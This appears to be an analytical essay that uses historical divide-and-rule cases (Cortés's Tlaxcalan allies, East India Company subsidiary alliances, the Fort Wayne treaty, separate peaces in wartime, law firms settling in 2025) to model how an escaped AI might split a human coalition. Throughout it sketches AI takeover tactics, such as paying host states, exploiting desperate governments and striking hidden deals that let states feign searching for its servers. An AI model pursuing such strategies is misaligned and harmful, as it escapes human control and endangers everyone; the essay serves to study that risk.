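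Tlaxcala's best chance to bargain came in the summer of 1520, after the Mexica had driven Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses. He retreated to Tlaxcala, and the Mexica offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance against him. According to Mexico News Daily, accepting would have finished him, but the Tlaxcalans refused, mostly out of hatred for the Mexica and probably also because they didn't trust them to keep their word. Tlaxcala was then a pivotal member of Cortés's alliance, and it used that position to demand more from him. Navarrete dates the new terms to October 1520. A post on a discussion list, *The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan*, lists them as permanent exemption from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of two neighbouring provinces.

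That list of terms needs some caution, because the Tlaxcalans had good reason to overstate what Cortés had promised them. In 1562 their town council was still reminding the Crown that he had promised to free them from tribute and give them several towns. They also made their meeting with him sound friendlier than it was. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which Diego Muñoz Camargo compiled for the king of Spain, shows local people greeting the Spaniards with turkeys, whereas a map by the neighbouring Otomi shows Spanish horsemen beheading people at the same encounter.

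The Tlaxcalans did gain lasting privileges. Spain recognised Tlaxcala as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic", gave its capital the title of city in 1535, and acknowledged its nobles. Exemption from tribute was harder to obtain, and the council petitioned and sued for it for almost two centuries. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes a collection of royal privileges compiled between 1732 and 1808, when Tlaxcalans were still reminding the Crown of what they had done for Cortés.

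The allies supplied more than 97 per cent of the soldiers, and for a while they also chose how to fight. Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but Navarrete argues that the allies made him take apart its tribute network first, city by city. This won them new partners and friendly dynasties, and it destroyed the income that Cortés had hoped to take over. The allies probably expected the war to end in the usual way, with a negotiated surrender and a new ruling faction in Tenochtitlan. But the Mexica leader Cuauhtémoc killed the rivals who might have negotiated. The war ended with the destruction of the city, and the allies, despite their numbers, could not decide what came afterwards.

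### The East India Company's subsidiary alliances

In 1780, Hyderabad, Mysore and the Marathas, three of the strongest powers in India, combined against the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. The Company returned a disputed district to Hyderabad, paid the Maratha ruler of Nagpur to stay out of the fighting, and made peace with the other Marathas in 1782. Mysore fought on without them for two more years, and the three never combined again.

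From 1798 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, used a more permanent deal called the *subsidiary alliance*. A ruler paid for Company troops stationed in or near his territory. The Company promised him protection, and he gave up the freedom to conduct his own foreign policy or hire other Europeans. A British official called the Resident lived at his court.

The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, had a clear reason to accept the East India Company's offer. The Marathas had beaten him in 1795 while the Company stayed neutral, and he had come to rely on about 14,000 soldiers led by French officers. Under the treaty of September 1798, he disbanded this force and paid about 2.4 million rupees a year for six battalions of the Company's Indian soldiers, which became the best troops in his country but took their orders from the Company.

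Hyderabad joined the East India Company's invasion of Mysore in 1799. Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan, died defending his capital, and Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, received part of Tipu's territory. In 1800, a little over a year later, the Nizam gave the Company nearly all the land he had won from Mysore in this war and the previous one in exchange for a larger Company force and a firmer promise of protection.

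The Company turned next to the Marathas, a confederacy of five great houses whose nominal head was the Peshwa at Poona. In October 1802, Holkar, the head of one house, defeated the armies of the Peshwa and of Sindhia, the head of another. The Peshwa fled to the coast and signed a subsidiary treaty with the Company on 31 December. He agreed to accept at least 6,000 Company troops and to hand over land that yielded 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company put him back in his capital in May 1803.

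A ruler in exile had almost nothing to gain by refusing the treaty. His signing it hurt the other houses much more than it hurt him, because it put the Company's army in the middle of their confederacy. Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur went to war over it in 1803. The Gaekwad of Baroda had already made his own arrangement with the Company, and Holkar, Sindhia's rival, stayed out. Sindhia and Nagpur lost and gave up large territories before the year ended. Holkar then fought the Company in 1804 without either of them.

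Of the three cases, this one is closest to the model of sequential offers, except that Wellesley's allies paid him, while the AI in the model pays the states that sign. Hyderabad was paying for the force that marched against Sindhia and Nagpur in 1803. An AI that could protect one state from another might similarly take payment in electricity and computers, and use them against the states that had not signed.

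### Fort Wayne and Tecumseh

The United States bought much of the land south of the Great Lakes through treaties with separate Native nations. In December 1786 a council of nations from the region told Congress that any sale of land needed the united voice of their confederacy and that it would regard treaties made with only some of its members as void. The confederacy defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791 but lost in 1794, and the next year its members gave up most of what is now Ohio.

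William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, resumed negotiating with whoever would sell. In September 1809 he gathered the Delaware, Potawatomi, Miami and Eel River peoples at Fort Wayne and asked for roughly three million acres. The Miami, who had a strong claim to the land, did not want to sell. The Potawatomi badly needed goods and had only a weak claim, so they pressed the Miami to agree. Harrison had found the seller with the least to lose, and Chan's result on ranking members also implies starting with that seller.

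The treaty promised 500 dollars a year each to the Delaware, the Miami and the Potawatomi, and 250 to the Eel River people, along with goods at the signing. The price is usually estimated at about two cents an acre, while the government charged settlers at least two dollars. The Wea and the Kickapoo also claimed the land, and Harrison made separate agreements with them before the end of the year.

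Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader who had taken no part in the treaty, rejected it when he met Harrison in August 1810. He said the land belonged to all the nations in common, so none could sell any of it without the consent of all. He also accused the Americans of marking out a separate tract for each nation to set them against one another. Harrison answered that if the Great Spirit had meant them to be one nation, he would not have given them different languages.

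Tecumseh's rule would have let any nation block a land sale, which would have ruled out the nearly free bribe that Dal Bó describes. But the rule did not bind chiefs who rejected it, and those who lived partly on annual payments had a reason to do so. The United States would deal with anyone willing to sign. Tecumseh threatened to kill the chiefs who had made the treaty, which suggests that he had few other ways to enforce the rule.

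Tecumseh spent the next year recruiting more nations. In November 1811, while he was away in the south, Harrison marched on the town where Tecumseh's followers were gathering and burned it after a battle. Tecumseh then fought on the British side in the War of 1812 and died in battle in 1813.

### How long the allies lasted

| Ally | Year of the deal | What ended the arrangement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
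| Tlaxcala | 1519 | Mexico's independence from Spain in 1821 | About 300 years |
| Hyderabad | 1798 | Annexation by independent India in 1948 | 150 years |
| The Peshwa | 1802 | His revolt in 1817, after which the Company took his lands | About 15 years |
| Delaware | 1809 | Departure from Indiana around 1820, under a treaty of 1818 | About 11 years |
| Potawatomi | 1809 | Forced march out of Indiana in 1838 | 29 years |
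| Miami | 1809 | Removal of most of the nation from Indiana in 1846 | 37 years |

These durations make the first two deals look better than they were. Tlaxcala lost a large part of its population to epidemics and had to defend its privileges in court for generations. Hyderabad had no independent foreign policy from the start, and in 1853 it handed over the administration of its richest cotton province to cover what it owed for troops under British officers. Still, both were far better off as political communities than the nations that signed at Fort Wayne.

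The most likely explanation is that Spain and Britain continued to need their allies. Tlaxcalans fought in Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Hyderabad stayed loyal during the Indian rebellion of 1857, after which the British stopped annexing princely states and began to rely on them. The American settlers wanted the land itself and had little use for Native labour or, once the wars with Britain were over, for Native soldiers.

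Six allies are too few to prove this, and the Peshwa's early end had more to do with his revolt. But the pattern is consistent with the argument that a stronger party keeps its promise as long as it needs something from the signatory.

### Are the conquistadors precedents for AI takeover?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Besides Cortés, he cited Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

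All three began with a tiny share of the power in the region, knew little about it, and quarrelled with their own side. Their technology was better than their opponents', but far from overwhelming. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and guesses that the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, learned in earlier conquests, also mattered. An AI with a modest lead in these skills might then take power without overwhelmingly better technology.

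*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later short talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. People obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a newcomer has to seem more likely to be obeyed than the rival claimants to the throne. In his original essay, Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them that ends with the advisers as the real rulers. The British Resident at Hyderabad may be a closer precedent for that outcome than Cortés.

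Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI. His summary also contains an error that bears on divide and rule. It describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs when Cortés took shelter there in 1520. The ally that saved Cortés had never been under Aztec rule. It was an independent state that had long resisted the empire, and it had joined him the year before.

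Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the limit. He points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox reached the Mexica only after Cortés had entered their capital and taken their emperor hostage. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies.

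He also tested himself by publishing a list of forecasts before reading one of the histories, then grading them in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had been 80 per cent confident that he would conclude Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without disease, and he did conclude that. He had been 65 per cent confident that the Aztecs would prove worse at diplomacy, but marked that one unclear. The Incas fitted his theory better, since they knew nothing about the conquest of Mexico, while Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out. Publishing forecasts in advance is a good habit, but he graded them himself against a nineteenth-century book, and readers complained that the criteria were vague and that historians have found much more evidence since.

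Disease helps explain what later happened to the local allies more than why they allied with the Spaniards. Tlaxcala joined them in 1519, before the first smallpox epidemic. Replying to a reader, Kokotajlo wondered whether disease had enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies after Tenochtitlan fell. If so, the epidemics caused the kind of shift in power that Powell describes, because the allies' numbers collapsed while more Spaniards kept arriving.

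His choice of cases is harder to defend. Three conquerors from one small part of Europe within a few decades look like more than luck, as he argues, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he picked Afonso by looking for another success. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas until they starved or gave up, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Without a count of the failures, his cases show that such a conquest is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

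One critic objected that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed fairly new and very unpopular empires by relying on local allies, and did much worse against the Maya, who were already fragmented. Another reader noted that people in Africa and Brazil played Europeans off against each other in places with no central government to capture. In Navarrete's account, everything Cortés knew about local politics came from his allies through his interpreter, Malintzin. On that view, Cortés was largely carrying out other people's plans, despite his reputation as a master of diplomacy.

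Kokotajlo replied to the critic that the local people had been conquered once they no longer had a realistic chance to expel the newcomers, even if Spanish control took much longer to reach most villages. This answers the complaint that "conquest" is the wrong word, but it does not support the claim that diplomatic skill explains the conquest. However, an escaped AI might not need to be a brilliant diplomat if its allies brought it their own plans against one another.

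The Maya are a problem for his model of conquest, which depends on capturing a central ruler. The world today has no central ruler, and its governments are more like the Maya cities than the Inca empire. The other two colonial cases suggest that fragmentation delays conquest but does not guarantee safety. The Company won its first large territory in India in 1757 but did not finally defeat the Marathas until 1818, and the United States spent about a century making treaties with Native nations.

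### Which parts of the analogy would hold

Tlaxcala resembled the badly treated fifth state in the earlier example. The Mexica could have ended their embargo at any time in sixty years, but when they made an offer in 1520, they needed Tlaxcala too much to be believed. Today, governments that are under heavy sanctions or face a much stronger enemy are the most likely to listen to an AI. Most have less to resent than Tlaxcala had, and many depend on trade with the states they would be betraying, so this part of the analogy would hold for only a few states. That may be enough if the AI needs only one host.

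Ignorance of what was coming excuses some of the allies more than others. Tlaxcala could not have known how large Spain's ambitions were or that an epidemic was on its way. Rulers in India had much more warning. By 1802 the Peshwa had seen what the Company did in Mysore and what Hyderabad had given up for its protection, and he signed anyway. The nations at Fort Wayne had even more warning, since they had watched American settlement advance for a generation and had once fought to prevent exactly this kind of treaty.

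Governments approached by an AI would be more like the Peshwa than the Tlaxcalans, because they could read about the conquistadors and about AI takeover. This should make them more careful, but the Indian and American cases suggest that knowledge alone does not stop a ruler who is desperate or who expects his neighbours to sign. An AI's capabilities could also still surprise them, since they would have to guess what it might be able to do in two years, while the Peshwa could judge the Company by what it had done over the previous forty.

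The analogy is least likely to hold for how long the allies stay useful. Spain needed Tlaxcalan soldiers for decades because it had no other way to get enough troops. An escaped AI would also need people at first, to build and guard its power stations and perhaps to fight for it, and during that time a host country could expect treatment more like Hyderabad's than the Miami's. Once the AI had enough robots of its own, it would mainly want land and energy, as the settlers wanted land.

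Tlaxcala could also appeal to the Spanish king when colonial officials ignored its privileges, and the king wanted loyal subjects and cared about being thought a just Christian ruler. The Company answered to its directors and to Parliament, and alarm in London at the cost of Wellesley's wars led to his recall in 1805, after which Holkar got generous peace terms. These restraints were weak, and in the United States they did not prevent the removals. But they existed because the conquerors belonged to societies that could disapprove of them, whereas a state cheated by an AI would have no king or parliament to petition.

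## Separate peaces in wartime alliances

A *separate peace* is one that a member of a wartime alliance makes with the enemy while its allies fight on. Allies who fear desertion tend to make one another pledge in writing not to do this, so a separate peace often breaks a promise, whereas Tlaxcala broke none to the Mexica when it joined Cortés. Some of these pledges held and others failed, so they offer some evidence about how far a coalition facing an AI could rely on a similar pledge.

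A government thinking of leaving a war compares the peace it can get now with what it expects from fighting on. Suppose that it values victory at 100 and defeat at 10, and that another year of war subtracts 15 from either. If it puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent, fighting on is worth 58, so it should refuse a peace worth 50. If a lost battle cuts that chance to 50 per cent, fighting on is worth only 40 and it should accept. A rumour that another ally is about to leave could lower the chance just as much. The allies can still keep the government in the war with a subsidy worth 12, which raises the value of fighting on to 52. They can also threaten to punish it for leaving. If it expects a penalty of 15, the peace is worth only 35, which is less than the 40 it expects from fighting on without a subsidy.

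### Prussia at Basel, 1795

Prussia and Austria went to war with revolutionary France in 1792, and Britain joined them the next year. In July 1793 Britain and Prussia each promised not to stop fighting without the other's consent.

By 1794 Prussia was running out of money. That April, Britain and the Dutch agreed to pay for 62,400 Prussian soldiers, whom they wanted to use in the Netherlands. But the Prussian army stayed on the Rhine, and in October Britain stopped paying. Prussia was also more concerned with Poland, where a revolt had broken out in the spring. In January 1795 Russia and Austria agreed between themselves how to divide what was left of Poland, and Prussia wanted its troops in the east to secure a good share.

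Prussia made peace with France at Basel on 5 April 1795. France agreed to withdraw from Prussia's lands east of the Rhine but kept those to the west until a general peace. In a secret article, France promised Prussia compensation if it kept the western lands permanently. A second agreement in May made northern Germany neutral under Prussian protection. Spain made its own peace with France in July, while Austria continued fighting.

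For the next ten years, Prussia seemed to have made an excellent bargain. It got Warsaw in the partition of Poland, and in 1803 it received German lands several times larger than the ones it had given up on the Rhine. But it stood aside in 1805, when Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. When Prussia finally fought him in 1806, Austria was too weak to help and the Russian army was too far away. Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in October, and the next year Prussia lost about half its territory and population. The defeat came more than eleven years after Basel, and Prussia could have joined the war of 1805, so the separate peace was only a distant cause.

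### Russia at Brest-Litovsk, 1918

On 5 September 1914, a month into the First World War, Britain, France and Russia agreed that none of them would make peace separately or demand peace terms without the others' consent. By the end of the year, Germany was trying to split them. 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives*, an encyclopedia article by the historian Ross Kennedy, describes the offers Germany made to Russia through a Danish shipping magnate, a former Russian premier and relatives of the Tsar. The offers peaked in the summer of 1915. Germany claimed to want only small border changes and some commercial treaties, and it offered Russian ships free passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean.

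The Tsar refused. His ministers believed that a war without gains in Poland and the Ottoman Empire would end in revolution. Russia's allies, Britain and France, had also made a better offer in the spring of 1915, when they promised it Constantinople and the straits themselves.

The revolution came anyway, in March 1917. That spring, a German politician and a Russian diplomat met in Stockholm and sketched a deal that would have restored Russia's pre-war border, perhaps with some changes. Poland would have become a new state and voted on whether to accept Russian sovereignty. The German chancellor wanted more, and his generals wanted much more. Russia's new Provisional Government didn't want a separate peace, because it expected Germany to use the respite to win in the west and then turn its whole strength on Russia.

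The Provisional Government asked its allies to work for a general peace without annexations. The allies largely ignored the request, partly because the Russian army was by then contributing little. A Russian offensive in July failed badly, and in November the Bolsheviks took power. They agreed to an armistice and used the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk to call for revolution in every country at war. When they balked at Germany's terms, the German army resumed its advance. Lenin then persuaded his party that more fighting was hopeless and that the party would lose power if it fought on.

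The treaty of 3 March 1918 required Russia to demobilise its army and give up control of Poland, Finland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces, home to some 55 million people. Germany might never have honoured the Stockholm sketch, but Russia had clearly lost most of its bargaining power in a year. Lenin kept what he cared about most, his hold on power, like the president in the earlier example who signs with an AI to stay in office.

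The treaty harmed Russia's former allies almost at once. Germany had been moving troops west since the armistice, and it launched a huge offensive in France eighteen days after the signing. Britain, France, the United States and Japan landed soldiers in Russia during 1918, at first mainly to keep supplies from the Germans and revive the eastern front, and later backed the Bolsheviks' opponents. But the allies Russia had deserted defeated Germany that November, which freed Russia from the treaty and allowed it to recover most of Ukraine in the years that followed, though not Finland or most of Poland.

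### Why Austria-Hungary stayed

Germany's main ally, Austria-Hungary, wanted peace as badly as Russia did. When Charles I became emperor in late 1916, his people were short of food and fuel and his subject nationalities were restless. In March 1917 he gave his brother-in-law, Prince Sixtus, a letter for the French in which he accepted the restoration of Belgium and Serbia and supported France's "just claims" to Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had held since 1871. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought Austria might really leave the war.

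Italy stopped the Allies' talks with Austria on a separate peace from getting further. It had joined the war to gain Austrian territory, and its foreign minister warned that it might break with the Allies unless it got everything it claimed. *The Power to Divide* (Crawford, 2022) argues that a state's own alliances can hinder its attempts to divide its opponents. Italy's objection fits that argument well, because the Allies would have had to risk losing Italy to win over Austria.

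In August a French officer offered Austria land at Germany's expense, apparently with the approval of the war minister but not of the rest of the French leadership. The offer encouraged Charles, but his foreign minister, Ottokar Czernin, had no interest in a separate peace, and the officer got no answer. Czernin and eventually Charles concluded that leaving was more dangerous than fighting on. They expected the Allies, if they won, to break their promises and let Italy, Serbia and Romania carve up the empire. Germany might also invade Austria-Hungary or cut off the economic aid on which it depended. Without German support, the monarchy might lose control of its nationalities.

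Charles stayed in the alliance with Germany because he trusted neither side and could expect his ally to hurt him sooner than his enemies could reward him. Affection for Germany had little to do with it, since he wrote privately that a smashing German victory would ruin his empire. Austria-Hungary asked for a separate peace only in late October 1918, when it was already breaking up.

### Troops and money at Chaumont, 1814

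Nineteen years after Basel, Prussia joined Austria, Britain and Russia in signing the Treaty of Chaumont against Napoleon. The four powers had invaded France, but in February 1814 he beat parts of their armies several times in quick succession, and the Austrians were tempted to settle. The treaty, dated 1 March, barred all four from negotiating separately with France or signing a peace or truce except by common consent. Each pair of powers signed its own agreement, making six in all.

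Besides making that promise, each of the four powers undertook to keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons. Britain also promised 5 million pounds for the year, to be divided equally among the other three and paid in monthly instalments, or about 139,000 pounds a month for each ally.

If the allies made peace with France before the end of the year, Britain would pay them through the end of the month in which they signed. It would also pay Austria and Prussia for two more months, and Russia for four, to bring their troops home. This gave each ally a reason to wait for a joint peace. The allies signed one on 30 May, which entitled Austria to seven months' money, or about 972,000 pounds. If Austria had made a separate peace at the end of March and Britain had then stopped paying, Austria would have received about 417,000 pounds.

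Each ally could also attach officers to the others' armies to report to its own government on what those armies did, so a commander who had quietly stopped fighting would have found it hard to hide.

The four powers also prepared for the period after the war, when each might worry about facing France alone. They agreed that for twenty years, if France attacked one of them, each of the others would send 60,000 men, to be ready within two months. Britain could instead pay 20 pounds a year for each infantryman and 30 for each cavalryman, or 1.3 million pounds a year for a full contingent of 50,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry. A member that can count on such help has less reason to make concessions in advance to win the enemy's goodwill.

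The pledge held, but the war lasted only a few more weeks. Paris fell on 31 March and Napoleon abdicated in April. By January 1815 the allies were quarrelling so badly over Poland and Saxony that Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France against Russia and Prussia. Napoleon's escape from Elba reunited the four powers within weeks. In a later treaty, printed in The Gazette, they again relied on the troops promised at Chaumont, this time in case France attacked the allied force stationed in France. Fear of France seems to have held them together more than the treaties did, although the old text saved them from negotiating new terms each time.

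### Germany's offers to Japan

Japan entered the First World War as Britain's ally on 23 August 1914. According to Ishizu's *Japan and the First World War*, it wanted the German base at Tsingtao in China and Germany's islands in the western Pacific. By 7 November it had taken the base and all the islands north of the equator. It then had little left to gain from fighting Germany, so it might seem an ideal target for a separate peace.

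In Crawford's terms, Germany had almost no reward power over Japan, which had already taken almost everything Germany could have given up in the region. In January 1915 the German envoy in Beijing offered Japan a free hand in East Asia and even money to conquer China. But Japan was already making sweeping demands on China without German help, and Germany could neither send a fleet to support Japan nor do it much harm if it refused.

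Japan joined the pledge against separate peace in October 1915. According to the Stratford Evening Post's *German Approaches to Russia and Japan* (1916), Japan's prime minister, Count Okuma, told a Tokyo newspaper in January 1916 that Germany had proposed a separate peace to Japan and Russia and that both had rejected it at once. Less than two weeks later, the German envoy in Stockholm began secret talks with his Japanese counterpart that lasted until mid-March. *Die Illusion des Sonderfriedens* (1983), a review of Akira Hayashima's archival study of these contacts, places Germany's main effort in Stockholm and a lesser one in Beijing.

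Japan's talks with Germany about a separate peace failed, and its allies rewarded it for staying. It signed an alliance with Russia in July 1916, and early in 1917 Britain, France, Russia and Italy secretly agreed to support its claims to what it had taken from Germany. Germany's interest may have helped Japan get these promises, because it showed the Allies that Japan had other choices. A member of a coalition against an AI could also use the AI's offer to win concessions from its partners, who would find it hard to tell whether it was bargaining with them or preparing to leave.

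Germany's task was harder than that of most dividers because Japan was already fighting on the other side. Crawford's *Germany Keeps the United States Neutral, 1914–16* covers a German success with a country that had not yet entered the war. He also counts as successes the realignment of Italy in 1915, Germany's pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and the neutralising of Spain in 1940 and 1941. None of those three countries was yet fighting the divider when it made the deal. Crawford chose these cases for study, so they can't establish a success rate. Still, an AI would probably find it easier to keep a government out of a coalition than to get it to leave one.

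### The United Nations of 1942

On 1 January 1942, three weeks after the United States entered the Second World War, the governments fighting Germany, Italy and Japan began signing the Declaration by United Nations. Twenty-six governments signed at first, and 47 had signed by the end of the war. Each promised to use its full resources against the countries it was at war with, and not to make a separate armistice or peace.

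The pledge covered only enemies "with which such government is at war", so the Soviet Union could sign while staying neutral towards Japan, which it did not attack until August 1945. A stricter pledge might have been more valuable in theory, but Stalin would have had good reason to refuse one that forced him to fight on a second front.

No signatory made a separate peace, although several feared that others would. In 1943 rumours spread of Soviet contacts with Germany in Stockholm, and historians still disagree about how serious any contacts were. In March 1945 American intelligence officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. Stalin, whose representatives had been kept out, accused his allies of making a secret deal. President Roosevelt angrily denied it.

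Hitler probably did most to keep the Soviet Union in the war. He had made a separate deal with Stalin in 1939 and broken it by invading in 1941, so Stalin had reason to distrust any new German offer, especially while Germany was still trying to conquer his country. The other Allies also helped keep the Soviet Union in the war. The United States sent it around 11 billion dollars' worth of supplies, and from January 1943 the United States and Britain publicly demanded unconditional surrender, which made it harder for any ally to negotiate a separate deal.

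### Members that fight apart

Most research on why alliances end has concerned peacetime. Alex Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) asks when countries abandon their partners during a war, and argues that battlefield events have a large influence. In particular, a country that fights independently of its partners is more likely to defect, because it is an attractive target for a wedge strategy, in which the enemy tries to split the coalition. The enemy can stop fighting on that country's front without stopping elsewhere, and can then move its troops to other fronts.

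The two clearest cases of desertion fit this argument. Prussia's army was on the Rhine while the allies paying for it wanted it in the Netherlands, and Russia fought Germany on a separate front. In 1814, by contrast, Austrian, Prussian and Russian troops were advancing through France together, and an Austrian withdrawal would have been awkward to carry out. But Japan and the Soviet Union also fought largely by themselves, and both stayed in their alliances. Germany approached Japan repeatedly but had too little to offer.

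Allies may also fight apart because their commitment to each other is already weak. Prussia kept its army away from the Netherlands partly because it cared more about its own interests than about Britain's, and those interests would have drawn it out of the war even if its soldiers had fought beside British ones. A statistical link between fighting on separate fronts and abandoning an ally therefore doesn't imply that moving the armies together would have kept the allies loyal.

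A coalition against an AI would have few shared fronts, because each government would search its own networks and guard its own power stations. By Weisiger's reasoning, almost every member would therefore be an attractive target for a separate deal.

### What a written pledge added

| Who made the pledge | Who left | How long the pledge lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Prussia, July 1793 | Prussia, April 1795 | 21 months |
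| Britain, France and Russia, September 1914 | Russia, March 1918 | 42 months |
| Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, March 1814 | Nobody | About a month, until Napoleon abdicated |
| Britain and France, March 1940 | France, June 1940 | Less than 3 months |
| 26 governments, January 1942 | Nobody | 44 months, until Japan surrendered |

The Anglo-French pledge of 1940 is the plainest failure. On 28 March, Britain and France promised not to make an armistice or peace except by mutual agreement. In June, with the German army in Paris, the French government asked to be released from this promise. Britain would agree only if the French fleet first sailed for British ports. France signed an armistice without meeting that condition. The pledge had entitled Britain to set the condition, but by then Britain had no means of enforcing it. On 3 July the British navy attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir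 in Algeria, killing nearly 1,300 sailors.

In 1795 and 1918, too, the pledge not to make a separate peace did little once a government had decided it couldn't go on fighting. Prussia had lost its subsidy and turned its attention to Poland. The Bolsheviks did not consider themselves bound by the Tsar's treaties. A promise between governments is especially weak when one of them falls, so an AI could look for a country where the opposition was about to take power.

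A pledge can have more effect on a government that would stay in an alliance if it trusted its partners to stay. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two states searching for an AI's servers, breaking a pledge lowers a state's payoff by 10 because others trust it less. Staying out is then worth 50 instead of 60, and each state needs to be only 37.5 per cent confident that the other will search, down from 50 per cent. Each state also has more reason for confidence because it knows the other faces the same penalty. But a penalty of 10 would hardly matter to a government that expected to lose 50 by staying.

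The pledge also seems to have given the Allies of 1917 a settled way of dealing with offers. The French told the British when they received Charles's letter, and again when a German official approached a former French premier that September. Germany then approached Britain through a Spanish diplomat, apparently offering concessions in the west for a free hand in the east. Lloyd George was tempted, but his colleagues were not. In October the British told their allies about the approach and replied to Germany that they would have to discuss any message with those allies. According to 1914-1918-online, the German foreign secretary had wanted only to split Britain from its allies while conceding little, and he now publicly declared that Germany would never give up Alsace-Lorraine.

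That reply made the offer much less useful to Germany, because an enemy can't use a secret concession to one ally against another who already knows about it. The pledge was only one reason for the reply. The French were wary of anything that might divide the coalition, and most British ministers believed that German gains in the east would endanger Britain later. Allies with those worries might well have told one another about the offer even without a written promise.

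The effect of Chaumont's ban on separate peace is hard to distinguish from that of the subsidy and the troops. Such a ban gave Japan very little extra reason to stay with its allies, because Japan already had what it wanted and its allies could offer it more. For the Soviet Union, its pledge probably mattered less than Hitler's record of breaking agreements. Austria-Hungary stayed in the war mostly because it feared the consequences of leaving, and it would have feared them whatever it had signed.

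Comparing desertion rates in alliances with and without a pledge against separate peace would be misleading, because governments write these pledges when they already fear desertion. Suppose that, without a pledge, the risk that a member deserts is 40 per cent in 100 alliances and 10 per cent in another 100, and that a pledge cuts either risk by a quarter. If 80 of the high-risk alliances and 20 of the low-risk ones adopt a pledge, members will desert in about 26 per cent of the alliances with a pledge and 16 per cent of those without. Pledges would then appear to increase desertion even though they reduced the risk in every alliance that adopted one.

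The bias can also go the other way and make pledges look more effective than they are. A government that already means to leave may refuse to sign, and an enemy may not bother to test an alliance that looks firm. Five pledges, all made by famous alliances in great wars, are far too few to correct for these biases.

### How far this applies to an AI

Governments in these wars knew roughly what kind of enemy they faced. Russian leaders could misjudge how much of the Baltic coast Germany would demand, but they knew that Germany wanted land, security and trade, and would still need neighbours to trade with after the war. A government that received an offer from an escaped AI might not know whether the AI wanted only to keep one datacentre or to take over the whole planet.

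A state that made a separate peace also usually survived it. Prussia lasted, the Bolsheviks stayed in power, and France regained its independence in 1944 after four terrible years. Romania accepted a harsh peace with Germany and its allies in spring 1918. It re-entered the war on 10 November, the day before the armistice, and afterwards gained Transylvania. A state that left one coalition could still join a later one, as Prussia did in 1813. If an AI used the time gained from a separate deal to become stronger than everyone else combined, there would be no later coalition for states to join.

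Wartime alliances could also recruit new members to replace those that left. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, eleven months before Russia left it, and American money and troops helped the Allies survive Russia's departure. A coalition of all the major powers against an AI would have no comparable power left to recruit. In that respect, the first great power to leave would do the coalition more harm than Russia did the Allies.

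A separate peace is also hard to hide for long, because the fighting stops and the enemy moves its troops to other fronts. Prussia could keep one article of its treaty secret, but it could not hide its withdrawal from the war. A deal with an AI might be easier to hide, because a government that had agreed to leave the AI's servers alone could still attend every coalition meeting and report that it had searched and found nothing.

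## Why companies settle separately

Companies can make separate deals faster than governments can, and often more quietly, because a few executives can sign without a parliament's approval. Companies are also easier to frighten, because their clients and staff can leave within days.

The biggest difference is that companies compete with one another. An ally that drops out of a war leaves the others in more danger, but a company's rivals can take its customers when it gets into trouble. Suppose a powerful party makes the same demand of two rival firms that earn 100 each, and giving in costs a firm 10. If both refuse, the powerful party backs down and both firms keep 100. If only one refuses, it loses clients worth 40.

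If those clients stop buying from either firm, the firm that gave in is left with 90. Each firm then prefers to refuse, as long as it trusts the other to refuse too. But if clients worth 30 move to the firm that gave in, it ends up with 120, and each firm does better by giving in, whatever the other does. Competition has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each other is no longer enough to protect the firms.

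The US government was in dispute with several law firms in 2025 and with an AI company in 2026. Both times it reached agreements with some firms while fighting others. The firms faced some of the same choices as firms bargaining with an escaped AI would, although an elected government that answers to courts is very different from such an AI.

### The law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against five large law firms. He ordered agencies to suspend security clearances for the firms' lawyers, end federal contracts and bar the firms' employees from federal buildings, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026).

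CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* explains why President Trump chose these firms. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential campaign, and WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Russian meddling in that election. Government lawyers argue that the president has authority over security clearances and may act against racial discrimination and national security risks at law firms. The firms that sued say Trump was punishing them for their clients and their lawyers' past work, and that lawyers who fear reprisals cannot represent anyone properly.

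Paul Weiss settled on 20 March, six days after Trump signed the order against it. A judge had already temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie, so Paul Weiss had reason to think it could win in court. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that a court victory would not help if clients still thought the firm was out of favour with the government. He had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but some were trying to recruit its lawyers and win over its clients.

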